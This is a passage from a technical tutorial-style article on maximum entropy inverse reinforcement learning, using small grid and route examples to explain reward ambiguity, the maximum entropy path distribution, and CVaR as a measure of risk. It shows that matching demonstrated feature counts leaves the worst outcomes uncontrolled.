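# Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and its indifference to risk when demonstrations are ambiguous

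## Learning a reward from behaviour, and what risk means here

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses examples of an agent's behaviour to infer the reward function that the agent appears to pursue. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for better ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting from a reward function and searching for behaviour that scores well. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced one family of IRL methods, maximum entropy IRL, and used it to model the route preferences of taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. Maximum entropy IRL picks the most random of all the ways of behaving that match the examples on average.

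People learn rewards from behaviour because rewards are hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, distance to other cars, distance to the curb and a mild preference for the middle lane. They admit that, although they drive competently, they could not confidently put numbers on those trade-offs. Engineers often adjust the numbers by hand until the behaviour looks right, but it is easier to show a machine some driving. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe how researchers inferred a reward over 24 features from an expert operator's helicopter flying, and a helicopter then used that reward to learn advanced manoeuvres.

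Behaviour is rarely consistent with only one reward, though. This ambiguity does little harm when the candidate rewards favour the same actions, but it can do great harm when they favour different ones and one reward heavily penalises the wrong action. Whether maximum entropy IRL protects against that harm is a question about risk, a term with two meanings in this field.

### A grid with an exit

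Most work on IRL describes the world as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for where each action leads, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a discount factor and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came earlier. Nine cells are enough to show all the parts:

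| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | white | white | white |
| **Middle** | white | red | red |
| **Bottom** | white | white | exit |

The states are the cells, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent in place. Moves on this floor are deterministic, so each transition probability is 0 or 1. The agent collects a reward for every step it spends on a coloured cell, and the episode ends at the exit, which gives no reward. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses a larger grid of the same kind to compare IRL methods.

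A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. It can be deterministic (always move down from a given state) or random (move down with probability 0.7, right with probability 0.3). Following a policy produces a path, and the return of the path is the total reward along it. In a discounted problem, a reward that arrives after $t$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

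Suppose each white cell gives a reward of −1. An agent starts at the top left, walks down the left side and then along the bottom, and stands on four white cells before it exits. Its return is −4 without discounting. With $\gamma = 0.95$ it is −(1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 + 0.857), or about −3.71. The examples below set $\gamma = 1$ to keep the sums in whole numbers.

Where the floor or the policy involves chance, the same policy can produce many paths, and its expected return is the average over them:

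$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t)\right]$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return that any policy can reach.

### Rewards built from features

A learner that had to find a separate reward for every state would need demonstrations that covered every state. Most early methods therefore assume that the reward depends on a few measured features of each state. If $\phi(s)$ is the list of feature values in state $s$ and $w$ is a list of reward weights, one per feature, then the reward is the weighted sum $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The grid has two features, "is white" and "is red", so two weights determine the reward function.

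Abbeel and Ng use this assumption to simplify the expected return. Substituting the weighted sum for the reward, and using the fact that the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, gives

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\right] = w \cdot \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right] = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature counts, which are the expected totals of each feature along a path, discounted if the problem is discounted. The walk down the left side and along the bottom has feature counts (4, 0), for four white cells and no red ones. With weights (−1, −2), its expected return is 4 × (−1) + 0 × (−2) = −4, as before.

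So two policies with equal feature counts have equal expected returns under every choice of weights, including the true weights that nobody knows. Approximate equality is enough for an approximate result. If $\mu_E$ stands for the demonstrator's feature counts, then

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\|_2\, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2$$

and when the weights have length at most 1, a policy whose feature counts lie within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's also comes within $\epsilon$ of its expected return. A learner can thus hope to do as well as the demonstrator, on average, without finding out what the demonstrator wanted.

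All of this depends on having the right features. Brown and colleagues point out that the linear form restricts little in principle, since a feature can be any function of the state, and a designer can even give every state-action pair its own feature. But the grid's "is red" feature treats both red cells alike. If one were paint and the other hot metal, no pair of weights could express the difference, and matching feature counts would no longer ensure a matching return. Abbeel and Ng show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest error that the features leave in the reward, so the bound is reassuring only when that error is small.

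### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

In an IRL problem, the learner is given everything in the Markov decision process except the reward, along with some paths that a demonstrator took. It has to find a reward function that explains those paths. Suppose the demonstrator starts at the top left and takes the all-white path, down and then across.

One explanation is that the reward is zero in every cell. Every policy is then optimal, including the demonstrator's. This explanation is useless because it fits any behaviour, but the basic statement of the problem does not rule it out.

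Many weights other than zero also fit the demonstration. Every shortest path from the top left crosses four cells before the exit, and the demonstrator took the only one that avoids red. That path is optimal under any weights that give white cells a negative reward and red cells a reward no higher than that, such as (−1, −2) or (−1, −20).

Working with feature counts does not remove the difficulty. A less careful demonstrator might have counts of three white cells and one red. Three shortest paths have these counts. One goes along the top and down the right side, and the other two pass through the red cell in the centre. An agent could also average three white and one red by tossing a coin at the start, taking the all-white path on heads and a path with two white and two red cells on tails. Abbeel and Ng use this kind of mixing in their method, because choosing between two policies with a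 biased coin gives the average of their feature counts, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

Ng and Russell (2000) recognised this problem early, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, called the size of that set "degeneracy", and offered what they described as natural heuristics for choosing from it. They favoured a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives, which rules out the all-zero reward. A wide margin is convenient for the learner, but demonstrators have no particular reason to want rewards that produce one.

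Abbeel and Ng gave up trying to recover the true reward. Their algorithm alternates between finding weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, and computing the optimal policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator a margin larger than a small chosen threshold. The output is a set of policies. A designer can inspect them and pick one, or mix them so that the combined feature counts come close to the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng say that the weights found along the way need not be the demonstrator's. Ziebart and colleagues objected that many mixtures satisfy the matching requirement and that the earlier work gave no rule for choosing between them, and proposed maximum entropy as that rule.

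More data of the same kind would not help much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the reward stays unidentifiable even when the learner has perfect information about optimal behaviour. For agents whose objective includes an entropy term, their remedy is to use demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough.

### Ambiguity that changes the right action

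Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying both weights by ten, from (−1, −2) to (−10, −20), doesn't change how policies rank. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a second harmless change, potential shaping. It assigns each state a number, called its potential, and adds to the reward of every move the potential of the state entered minus that of the state left. Along a path, these additions cancel except at the two ends, so all paths from a given start to the exit gain the same amount and the best path remains the best.

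Adding a constant to the reward can change which policy is optimal when the agent can end the process. Arora and Doshi state that an optimal policy stays optimal under any affine transformation of the reward, meaning a rescaling plus a constant. This is true when the process runs forever or for a fixed number of steps, but not in a grid with an exit that ends the process. Adding 2 to the reward of each coloured cell there changes (−1, −2) to (1, 0), and the agent then does best by never leaving.

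The harmful kind of ambiguity shows up when the learner starts somewhere the demonstrator never went. Put it at the top right. The shortcut goes straight down through one red cell to the exit, with feature counts (1, 1). The all-white detour runs back along the top, down the left side and along the bottom, with feature counts (6, 0). Under the two sets of weights that both explain the demonstration perfectly, the returns are:

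| Reward weights (white, red) | Shortcut | Detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | −3 | −6 | shortcut |
| (−1, −20) | −21 | −6 | detour |

With white at −1, the shortcut is better whenever the reward for red is above −5. The demonstration shows only that this reward is −1 or lower. Demonstrations are ambiguous, as the term is used here, when they are consistent with several reward functions under which different actions are best in at least one state. Gleave and Toyer observe that these differences may arise only in states the demonstrations never reached, and that asking a person to compare options directly can avoid the ambiguity but requires more work from that person.

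Arora and Doshi warn against scoring a learned policy by how often it agrees with the demonstrator's, because two policies can differ in just one state and that state can decide whether the task succeeds. They recommend comparing the two policies' values under the true reward. This is possible only in tests where the experimenter chose the reward, since otherwise the true reward is unknown.

### Two sources of risk

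Outcome risk is the spread in total reward caused by chance in the environment or the policy when the reward function is known. Suppose the weights are known to be (−1, −20), but the floor of the middle-left cell is wet, and one in ten moves down from there slides the agent right into the red centre cell. The agent then continues down and out. An agent on the all-white path from the top left gets −4 nine times in ten and −23 once in ten, for an expected return of −5.9. An agent that chooses its moves at random creates outcome risk even on a dry floor.

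Reward risk is the spread in a policy's expected return that comes from not knowing which reward function is true. If the floor were dry and the agent took the shortcut from the top right, it would certainly cross one white cell and one red cell. Its return could still be −3 or −21, depending on a weight that can't be determined from the demonstration.

Brown and colleagues call uncertainty about the reward epistemic and uncertainty from the environment's transitions aleatoric. Information about the demonstrator's preferences can eliminate reward risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk of slipping on a wet floor. A method can also guard against only one of these risks, so calling it "robust" or "risk-averse" means little without specifying which.

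### Averages, value at risk and CVaR

Measuring either risk takes a list of possible results and a convention about direction. Throughout, results are returns, so lower values are worse and a cautious agent wants its risk measures to be high. (Finance texts often list losses instead, and there the signs flip.)

Take the shortcut from the top right again. Suppose that after seeing the demonstration the learner considers ten reward functions equally plausible, a very small example of what statisticians call a posterior. White costs 1 in all ten. Red costs 2 in four of them, 3 in three, and 4, 5 and 20 in the others. The ten returns of the shortcut, from best to worst, are

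−3, −3, −3, −3, −4, −4, −4, −5, −6, −21.

The detour returns −6 under all ten.

A risk-neutral agent ranks options by their average value, regardless of spread. The shortcut averages −5.6, so the agent takes it. That average includes the rare disaster of −21, weighted by its probability of one in ten, but the agent would not accept a lower average to avoid it.

Value at risk at level $\alpha$ is the highest value that the result reaches or exceeds with probability at least $\alpha$. At level 0.8, the shortcut's value at risk is −5, because eight of the ten returns are −5 or better. The measure does not depend on how far the other two fall below −5, so changing −21 to −2,001 would leave it the same.

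Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average return over the worst fraction $1-\alpha$ of cases. At level 0.8, it is the average of the worst two of the ten returns, −6 and −21, which is −13.5.

| At level 0.8 | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −5.6 | −6 |
| Value at risk | −5 | −6 |
| CVaR | −13.5 | −6 |

The detour is the better choice only under CVaR. Brown and colleagues prefer CVaR to value at risk partly because it accounts for the whole tail. They also prefer it because it leads to a linear program that a computer can solve efficiently, whereas finding a policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves all such problems quickly).

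Lists with a finite number of entries need some care. A common definition of CVaR averages every result at or below the value at risk. Applied to the list above it would take in −5, −6 and −21, which is three cases in ten instead of two, and give about −10.7. Brown and colleagues therefore use a formula that holds for any distribution:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, \sigma - X)\big]\right)$$

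$X$ is the uncertain result and $\sigma$ is a trial threshold. Setting $\sigma$ to −5 gives shortfalls of 1 and 16 for the two worst returns and 0 for the rest, an average of 1.7. Dividing this average by 0.2 gives 8.5, and subtracting 8.5 from −5 gives −13.5. No other threshold gives a higher number.

How much weight the tail deserves depends on the task. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. Both face reward risk, because neither has seen a demonstration of the new thing. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the vacuum cleaner can reasonably go by the average and keep cleaning, since a wrong guess about a carpet does little harm. The level $\alpha$ sets how much of the tail the measure covers, and Brown and colleagues use 0.95 for their red and white grid. On a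 list of only ten equally likely results, the worst 5% falls entirely within the worst entry, so the shortcut's CVaR at that level is that entry's value, −21.

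## How maximum entropy produces matched feature counts and a random policy

To choose among policies with the same feature counts, Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy from statistics, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957. Under this principle, a statistician who knows only some averages adopts the most spread-out probability distribution that has those averages.

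Entropy measures the spread. If $P(\tau)$ is the probability of path $\tau$, then

$$H(P) = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. Entropy is zero when one path is certain and reaches its maximum of $\log n$ when all $n$ paths are equally likely.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the principle to whole paths. On a floor where moves never slip, an agent controls which path it takes, so it can produce any distribution over paths by randomising its moves. (Random transitions take some of that control away, and a causal form of the method from 2010 deals with them.)

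### Three routes with the same average

Suppose an agent can reach its exit by three routes, which are alike except that they cross 0, 1 and 2 red cells. The demonstrator takes the route with no red cells 60% of the time, the one-red route 40% of the time, and the two-red route never. It crosses an average of 0.4 red cells per trip.

Other mixtures have the same average. If the two-red route has probability $t$, the one-red route must have probability $0.4 - 2t$, which leaves $0.6 + t$ for the clean route. Any $t$ from 0 to 0.2 works.

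| Clean | One red | Two red | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.673 |
| 65% | 30% | 5% | 0.791 |
| 68.2% | 23.6% | 8.2% | 0.807 |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.802 |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.500 |

Entropy peaks near $t = 0.082$, so maximum entropy IRL picks the mixture in the middle row.

We can interpret the peak by counting sequences of trips. If 100 trips cross 40 red cells in total, about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ sequences contain 60 clean trips and 40 one-red trips. About $1.5 \times 10^{33}$ sequences, roughly 110,000 times as many, contain 68 clean, 24 one-red and 8 two-red trips. No other split with the same total has more. Someone who knew only the total, and thought every sequence equally likely, would expect a split close to 68, 24 and 8.

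Besides the total, the learner has the individual trips, none of which took the two-red route, but it loses that fact when it reduces the demonstrations to an average. Behaviour cloning, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes as learning a mapping from states to actions directly, would keep the 60/40 split here, but it would have no reward function to use on a new floor.

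### Deriving the path form

Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the total of each feature along path $\tau$, without discounting, and let $\mu_E$ be the demonstrated feature counts. The problem is to maximise $H(P)$ subject to

$$\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi(\tau) = \mu_E \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$$

The usual method for a constrained maximum is to form a Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective after multiplying it by an unknown number, its multiplier. Here the multipliers are a vector $w$, with one entry per feature, and a single number $\lambda$:

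$$\Lambda = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) + w\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau)\phi(\tau) - \mu_E\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big)$$

Differentiating with respect to the probability of one path and setting the result to zero gives

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + w\cdot\phi(\tau) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for the probability, and choosing $\lambda$ so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the path form:

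$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\tau')}$$

The sum $Z(w)$ is the partition function. The original problem contains no reward, and the vector $w$ enters only to make the averages match. But $w\cdot\phi(\tau)$ has exactly the form of a path's return under a linear reward, so the multipliers can serve as reward weights. Gleave and Toyer call this reading "(somewhat) justified" because the resulting policy solves a softened version of the ordinary planning equations.

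A short argument confirms that this distribution really has the highest entropy. Let $Q$ be any other distribution with the same feature counts. Because $\log P(\tau)$ is linear in the features, its average is the same under $Q$ as under $P$, and therefore

$$H(P) - H(Q) = \sum_\tau Q(\tau)\log\frac{Q(\tau)}{P(\tau)}$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $Q$ to $P$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So no other distribution that matches the feature counts has as much entropy as $P$. For the three routes, the demonstrator's own 60/40 mixture has 0.807 − 0.673 = 0.134 nats less entropy.

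Solving for the weight takes only a quadratic equation. Write $x = e^{w}$, where $w$ is the weight on red. The three routes then have probabilities proportional to 1, $x$ and $x^2$, and matching the average requires

$$\frac{x + 2x^2}{1 + x + x^2} = 0.4, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1.6x^2 + 0.6x - 0.4 = 0$$

The positive root is $x \approx 0.3465$, which gives $w \approx -1.06$ and the probabilities 68.2%, 23.6% and 8.2%.

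The path distribution is unique, but the weights need not be, so *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) overstates the result when it says that the method leads to a unique reward and so resolves the ambiguity. Suppose a learner considers only the six shortest paths from the top left of the nine-cell grid. Each crosses four cells before the exit, so adding the same constant to both weights multiplies every term in the partition function by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. White and red weights of (0, −0.69) and (−1, −1.69) therefore give the same path distribution and fit any set of these demonstrations equally well. But they imply different choices for an agent at the top right, which must take either a shortcut through one red cell or an all-white detour. Under (0, −0.69), the shortcut returns −0.69 and the detour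 returns 0, so the detour is better. Under (−1, −1.69), the shortcut returns −2.69 and the detour returns −6, so the shortcut is better.

### The same weights maximise the likelihood

There is another way to arrive at the same weights. Assume from the start that the demonstrator chooses paths with probability proportional to $e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\tau)}$, and look for the weights that make the observed paths most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

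$$L(w) = w\cdot\mu_E - \log Z(w)$$

Ziebart and colleagues state that maximising this likelihood is equivalent to maximising entropy under the feature constraints, and Gleave and Toyer prove it for the causal form. For paths, the equivalence follows from substituting the exponential distribution back into the Lagrangian. The term for the constraint on total probability vanishes, leaving $\log Z(w) - w\cdot\mu_E$, which is $-L(w)$. The multipliers minimise this expression, so they also maximise the likelihood.

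With the three routes, a weight of zero on red gives an average log-probability of −1.099 per trip, and the best weight gives −0.807. The second number is the negative of the entropy in the table, as it must be when the feature averages match. The demonstrator's own mixture would give −0.673, but no weight on red can produce that mixture.

The slope of $L$ has a simple form, because the derivative of $\log Z(w)$ is the average feature total under the model:

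$$\nabla L(w) = \mu_E - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)$$

The slope is the demonstrator's feature counts minus the learner's. At each step, a computer raises the weight of each feature that the learner collects too little of and lowers the weight of each feature that it collects too much of. At $w = 0$ the learner takes the three routes equally often and averages one red cell, so the slope is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. A step of size 1 moves the weight to −0.6, and the average drops to 0.62. The next step moves the weight to −0.82 and the average to 0.51. The steps shrink as the gap closes, and the weight stops changing only when the counts match, at $w = -1.06$.

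$L$ is concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. (Ziebart and colleagues and Snoswell and colleagues both write "convex", which is true of $-L$.) At the maximum, the learner has the same expected return as the demonstrator under any reward that is linear in the features, by the linear argument from Abbeel and Ng.

A learner has to estimate $\mu_E$, treated as known so far, from a limited number of trips. If four of ten observed trips pass through one red cell, the weight is −1.06. It would be −1.34 if three did and −0.83 if five did. Ziebart and colleagues note that, for bounded features, standard sampling arguments give a bound on the error in the estimated counts that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

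### Why the policy is random

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so any finite weights give every feasible path some probability. This includes the two-red route that the demonstrator avoided, which the learner takes on about one trip in twelve, however bad that route turns out to be. Paths with equal returns are equally likely. Otherwise, the path with the higher return is more likely by a factor of $e$, or about 2.72, for each unit of difference.

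This makes the size of the weights meaningful. Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged but greatly changes the path form. At a red weight of −10.6 instead of −1.06, the learner would touch red about once in 40,000 trips. A large weight can therefore mean that the demonstrator strongly dislikes red or that they choose very consistently, and the path form does not distinguish between these explanations. Accordingly, Gleave and Toyer's theorem on changes that preserve a maximum entropy policy allows potential shaping but not rescaling.

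Gleave and Toyer treat the randomness mainly as a model of the demonstrator's mistakes. People often behave suboptimally, and a model that gave suboptimal paths zero probability could not fit their behaviour. An engineer who accepts this reading may prefer to keep the learned weights but replace the random policy with the optimal policy for those weights. In the example, the optimal policy always takes the clean route. It crosses no red cells, while the demonstrator crosses 0.4 on average, so their feature counts no longer match. The random policy's guarantee of equal expected return therefore does not extend to the optimal policy.

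### Computing the counts without listing the paths

Each gradient ascent step requires the learner's feature counts, but adding them up path by path soon becomes infeasible as the grid grows. A grid of 20 by 20 cells has about 35 billion shortest paths between opposite corners. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the paths by sweeping over the cells twice, once backward from the exit and once forward from the start.

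In the nine-cell grid, the only moves allowed are right and down, and the trial weights are 0 for white cells and −log 2 (about −0.69) for red cells. Each path's score is $e$ to the power of its return, so it starts at 1 and halves with every red cell.

The backward pass gives each cell the total score of all paths from it to the exit. The exit gets 1. For any other cell, the learner adds the totals of the cells it can reach in one move, then multiplies by $e$ to the power of the cell's reward. The red centre cell leads to bottom centre, with a total of 1, and to middle right, with a total of ½, so its own total is ½ × (1 + ½) = ¾.

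These totals determine the action probabilities. From the top left, moving down leads to a total of 7/4 and moving right to a total of 5/4, so the agent moves down with probability (7/4)/3, or 7/12. The forward pass starts with probability 1 at the top left and distributes it through the grid according to these probabilities.

| Total score to the exit; probability of a visit | Left | Centre | Right |
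|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3; 1 | 5/4; 5/12 | 1/2; 1/6 |
| **Middle** | 7/4; 7/12 | 3/4 (red); 1/2 | 1/2 (red); 1/3 |
| **Bottom** | 1; 1/3 | 1; 2/3 | exit |

The expected number of red cells is the sum of the expected visits to the two red cells, ½ + ⅓ = ⅚. Listing the six paths gives the same answer. One path has no red cells and a score of 1, three have one red cell and a score of ½, and two have two red cells and a score of ¼. If the demonstrated count is 0.4, the slope for red is 0.4 − 0.833 = −0.433, so the learner lowers the red weight and repeats both passes.

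The red weight settles at about −1.77 if the white weight stays at 0. In the three-route example, which had the same average of 0.4, it settled at −1.06. The weights differ because the grid has five paths that touch red for each one that does not, so the learner needs a larger penalty to hold the average down. The recovered weight therefore describes the demonstrator's preference only relative to the set of paths that the modeller includes in the sum.

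The logarithm of a cell's total is its soft value. Ordinary planning gives each cell the return of the best path onward. The backward pass replaces that maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and Gleave and Toyer call this soft value iteration. The best path from the top left has a return of 0, but the soft value there is log 3, about 1.10, because soft value depends on the number of routes onward as well as their returns.

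In the full grid an agent can double back or walk into a wall, so there are infinitely many paths. Ziebart and colleagues warn that the partition function can then diverge even when every reward is negative. Averaged over the six white cells, slightly more than three of the four moves keep the agent on white. With each extra step, the number of paths that stay on white more than triples, while a white reward of −1 divides each path's score by only 2.72. The sum diverges, so the weights (−1, −2) define no path distribution on this grid unless the modeller limits path length. Ziebart and colleagues note that the partition function converges for the weights that maximise entropy when the demonstrations end in a finite number of steps. Their algorithm also cuts paths off at a large fixed length, and for the Pittsburgh road network they compared each taxi trip only with a smaller class of reasonably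 good paths.

Snoswell and colleagues found that neither the 2008 version of the two passes nor a 2010 revision always computes the exact feature counts. In their counterexample, where transitions are completely random, the published forward pass gives every state the same number of visits whatever the reward, but the model it is meant to compute assigns higher probability to paths through high-reward states. They replaced the passes with an exact pair and reported errors more than ten times smaller on a 16-state test with slippery moves. They also added a dummy final state that pads short demonstrations to the length of the longest one, so that running time grows linearly with that length instead of quadratically.

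### Label bias

Some earlier probabilistic methods did not need to sum over whole paths. They assigned each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q^*}$, where $Q^*$ is the expected return from taking that action and then behaving optimally. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the problem with this approach using a map of three equally good paths from A to B. At A, the driver chooses between path 3 and a road that later splits into paths 1 and 2.

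The two choices at A have equal $Q^*$, so an action-by-action model gives each a probability of one half. Paths 1 and 2 then split the shared road's half, so the three paths have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. The path form gives each path one third. In the backward pass, the shared road gets the combined score of two paths and path 3 gets the score of one, so the driver takes the shared road two times in three.

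Researchers who work on labelling sequences call this problem label bias. The action-by-action model divides probability separately at each junction, so a path loses probability merely because its road branches again later. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose paths 1 and 2 each return 0 and path 3 returns −0.5. The action-by-action model gives path 3 a probability of 38% and the other two 31% each, which makes the worst path the most likely one. The path form gives path 3 a probability of 23% and the others 38% each. When inferring rewards, a learner with the biased model would have to attribute part of the road layout's effect to the driver's preferences.

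A related weakness of the path form is that its probabilities depend on how paths are counted. If a mapmaker splits path 3 into two identical lanes and treats them as separate paths, the model doubles the odds of taking that road, although nothing about the driver has changed.

### When the demonstrator never touches red

If the demonstrator always takes the clean route of the three, the demonstrated count is 0. The learner's count is positive at any finite weight, because the model gives every red route some probability, so no finite weight matches the demonstrations. The slope, which is the demonstrated count minus the learner's count, is therefore always negative, and the weight decreases forever.

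The weight falls more and more slowly because the slope shrinks along with the learner's count. After a thousand steps of size 1, the weight is only about −7 and the learner still touches red about once in a thousand trips. The weight rises in the same way when every demonstration takes the two-red route. Finite weights exist only if some distribution that gives every available path a positive probability has the demonstrated feature counts. This condition often holds when the demonstrator sometimes errs, but it fails when the demonstrator always takes the uniquely cleanest route.

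A modeller can stop the weight's descent by bounding the weight or by regularising, which means subtracting a penalty for large weights from the likelihood. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that maximising $L(w) - \beta|w|$ is equivalent to maximising entropy when the learner's red count only has to be within $\beta$ of the demonstrated count. For the demonstrator who never touches red, a tolerance of $\beta = 0.05$ gives a weight of −3.04, and the learner touches red cells at exactly the tolerated rate per trip. A tolerance of 0.01 gives a weight of −4.61.

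So the modeller's choice of $\beta$ determines the recovered penalty for red. An optimal agent with only a mild dislike of red could still avoid it on every trip. Under the path form, however, a perfect record is evidence of strong dislike, because an agent with a mild dislike would sometimes have entered red. That inference is unfounded if the demonstrator doesn't randomise as the model assumes.

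Training doesn't change the weight of a feature that no available path contains. Suppose the demonstrator's floor has no blue cells. The demonstrated count and the learner's count for blue are then both zero at every weight, so the slope is zero and the blue weight stays where it started, usually at 0. If it is 0 and the learner has settled on a weight of −1 for white, the learner will rate blue above white on any later floor that has both, even though the data contain no evidence about blue.

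### Replacing the features with a neural network

Everything so far relies on someone choosing the features in advance. But the likelihood requires only a return for each path, so a neural network with parameters $\theta$ can supply the rewards instead. The slope becomes the demonstrator's average of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$, summed along the path, minus the learner's. Here $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ is the change in the network's reward per unit change in each parameter.

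Gleave and Toyer point out that the argument from matching features and maximising entropy no longer applies in its old form when the reward is a neural network, although the method still appears to work well in practice. Part of the argument still holds if the network's last layer is linear. Wherever the training gradient is zero, the learner matches the demonstrator's average on the inputs to that layer. But equal returns require the true reward to be linear in these learned features, and there is no particular reason to expect that. The likelihood is also no longer concave in general, so training from a different starting point can produce a different reward.

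Gleave and Toyer describe the main methods that grew out of maximum entropy IRL. Maximum Entropy Deep IRL learns rewards in grid worlds from pixels. Guided Cost Learning replaces the backward and forward passes with weighted samples of paths. Adversarial IRL trains a reward network to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the learner's, while training the learner to make them indistinguishable.

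## Why matching averages leaves the worst outcomes uncontrolled

A learner that exactly matches the demonstrator's feature counts also matches the demonstrator's expected return, whatever the true reward weights are. This guarantee is the best reason to consider maximum entropy IRL safe, because it holds even if the learner never finds the right reward.

### The equal-return guarantee

The guarantee follows from the linear form of the return. If $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $\pi_E$ the demonstrator's, their expected returns under any weights $w$ differ by

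$$w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E = w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\big) = 0$$

Conversely, if the learner's counts differ from the demonstrator's by a vector $d$, then under the weights $-d$ the learner's return is lower by $\|d\|^2$. So matching the demonstrator's return under every linear reward requires matching every count.

The guarantee covers reward risk as well as averages. Suppose the penalty per red cell is 2, 5 or 20, and nobody knows which. A demonstrator that crosses 0.4 red cells per trip on average has an expected return of −0.8, −2 or −8 in the three cases. A learner that matches this average has the same expected return in each case, and therefore the same CVaR at every level under any posterior. So the learner adds no reward risk for anyone who was content with the demonstrator's behaviour without knowing the exact penalties.

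One version of Brown and colleagues' risk measure makes this comparison directly. For each candidate reward, it subtracts the demonstrator's return from the policy's return, then takes the CVaR of the differences. A policy whose feature counts exactly match the demonstrator's has a difference of zero under every candidate.

The match has to be exact when some penalties are large. For the demonstrator who never touches red, a modeller had to allow the learner a small tolerance, such as 0.05 red cells per trip. If the penalty for each red cell is 100, that learner loses 5 per trip on average, while the demonstrator loses nothing. Sampling error has the same effect. Abbeel and Ng's error bound assumes a weight vector of length at most 1, so here it is 100 times looser.

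### Equal averages, unequal tails

In the three-route example, the routes cross 0, 1 and 2 red cells. The demonstrator takes them 60%, 40% and 0% of the time, and the learner 68.2%, 23.6% and 8.2%. We assume each red cell adds a penalty of 10 and nothing else is penalized.

| Average return over | Demonstrator | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| All trips | −4 | −4 |
| Worst half | −8 | −8 |
| Worst fifth | −10 | −14.1 |
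| Worst tenth | −10 | −18.2 |
| Worst twentieth (CVaR at 0.95) | −10 | −20 |

This is outcome risk. The penalty for red is known and moves always have their intended effect, so all the variation in losses comes from the policy's randomness. The demonstrator never loses more than 10 on a trip, but the learner loses 20 on about one trip in twelve.

Maximum entropy IRL does not systematically make tails worse. A more reckless demonstrator could reach the same average by taking the clean route 80% of the time and the two-red route 20% of the time. The learner would settle on the same mixture as before, but its worst fifth of trips would average −14.1, compared with the demonstrator's −20. Because the learner matches only the average of 0.4, it reproduces neither demonstrator's attitude to risk.

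The problem is worse when harm grows faster than the feature count. Suppose a robot's wheels survive one hot red cell but melt on the second, for a loss of 100. The first demonstrator's wheels never melt, but the learner's melt on 8.2% of trips, an average loss of 8.2 per trip. Now even the average rewards differ, because the reward is no longer linear in the number of red cells.

A designer who foresees the problem can add a feature that equals 1 on any path with two red cells. This feature averages zero in the demonstrations, so a learner that matches both averages must reproduce the demonstrator's 60/40 split. But in a Markov decision process, a feature can depend only on the current state and action, so the state would also have to record whether the robot has already crossed a red cell. Each additional threshold that matters needs another feature and another bit of memory in the state.

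### Starting states that the demonstrations leave out

The demonstrated feature counts are averages over the demonstrator's starting states, weighted by how often it started in each. The guarantee holds for that mixture of starting states, but not necessarily for any one of them.

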